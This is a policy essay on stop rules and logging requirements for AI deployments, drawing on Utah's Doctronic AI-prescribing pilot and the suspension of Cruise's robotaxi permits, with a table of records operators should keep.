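Without a rule of this kind, people start arguing about whether to stop only after concerns arise. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, complaining that nobody had consulted it. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state refused because physicians were still reviewing every decision. That was a reasonable answer for the first stage, but it did not establish what would stop the pilot later.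 The agreement lets the office end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but its termination clause sets no threshold. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths". The state later removed two drugs from the list and involved the board before approving Nolla. A physician chosen by the board now oversees Nolla's reviews, so the company does not choose its own checker.

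Cruise's permits show a different failure. In August 2023, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a Cruise car dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco. The department did not suspend the driverless permits until 24 October, when it said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the footage it first saw ended before the dragging, though Cruise said it had shown the full video. The regulator clearly had the power to stop the service, but for three weeks its decision depended on evidence that the company held.

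A crash count would not have helped much without the mileage to calculate a rate. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable driverless crashes, 38 of them in 2023, but Cruise did not publish the mileage that IIHS needed. Regulators could add a rule about evidence, such as an automatic pause if a company does not hand over complete recordings within two days of an injury, so that the company loses money for every day it withholds them.

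Review points need a similar default. A pilot that moves to the next stage once it reaches a certain number of patients may expand even though the results are poor or nobody has read them. Two other Utah pilots, for medicine refills and pelvic floor therapy, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so the release stays at its current size until somebody has looked at the evidence.

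### What operators have to log

Evidence from use is useful only if someone can reconstruct both the failures and the number of opportunities to fail. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 federal crash records described only 977 incidents. Companies had redacted nearly all the accounts at least in part, and some completely. The researchers think reading accounts one by one will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

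| Record | Robotaxi | Prescribing AI | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles by month, city and software version, and whether the car was empty | Requests by drug, patient group and version | Nobody can calculate a rate |
| Who was in control | Software, onboard driver or remote operator just before impact | AI alone, or physician before or after sending | The AI gets credit or blame for human decisions |
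| Each failure, once | One record per crash, with a standard injury scale | One record per error, with its severity | Duplicates inflate the count and minor cases hide serious ones |
| What the system received and did | Sensor recordings, uncut | Patient's answers, photographs and the order | Investigators depend on the company's account |
| What happened next | Police and medical reports | Follow-up of patients, including those who stop using the service | Delayed harm never enters the record |

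Utah's agreement with Doctronic covers part of this. Its monthly reports include accepted and refused requests, how often physicians agreed with each, complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. But the agreement relies on the company to learn of any harm. A regulator could fill that gap by matching the service's patients with hospital and pharmacy records, subject to privacy law.

The log should also record changes to the reporting rules. In June 2025 NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting robotaxi crashes, which removed many trivial incidents from the federal data. A fall in reported crashes after that date may therefore come from the new threshold rather than from safer cars.
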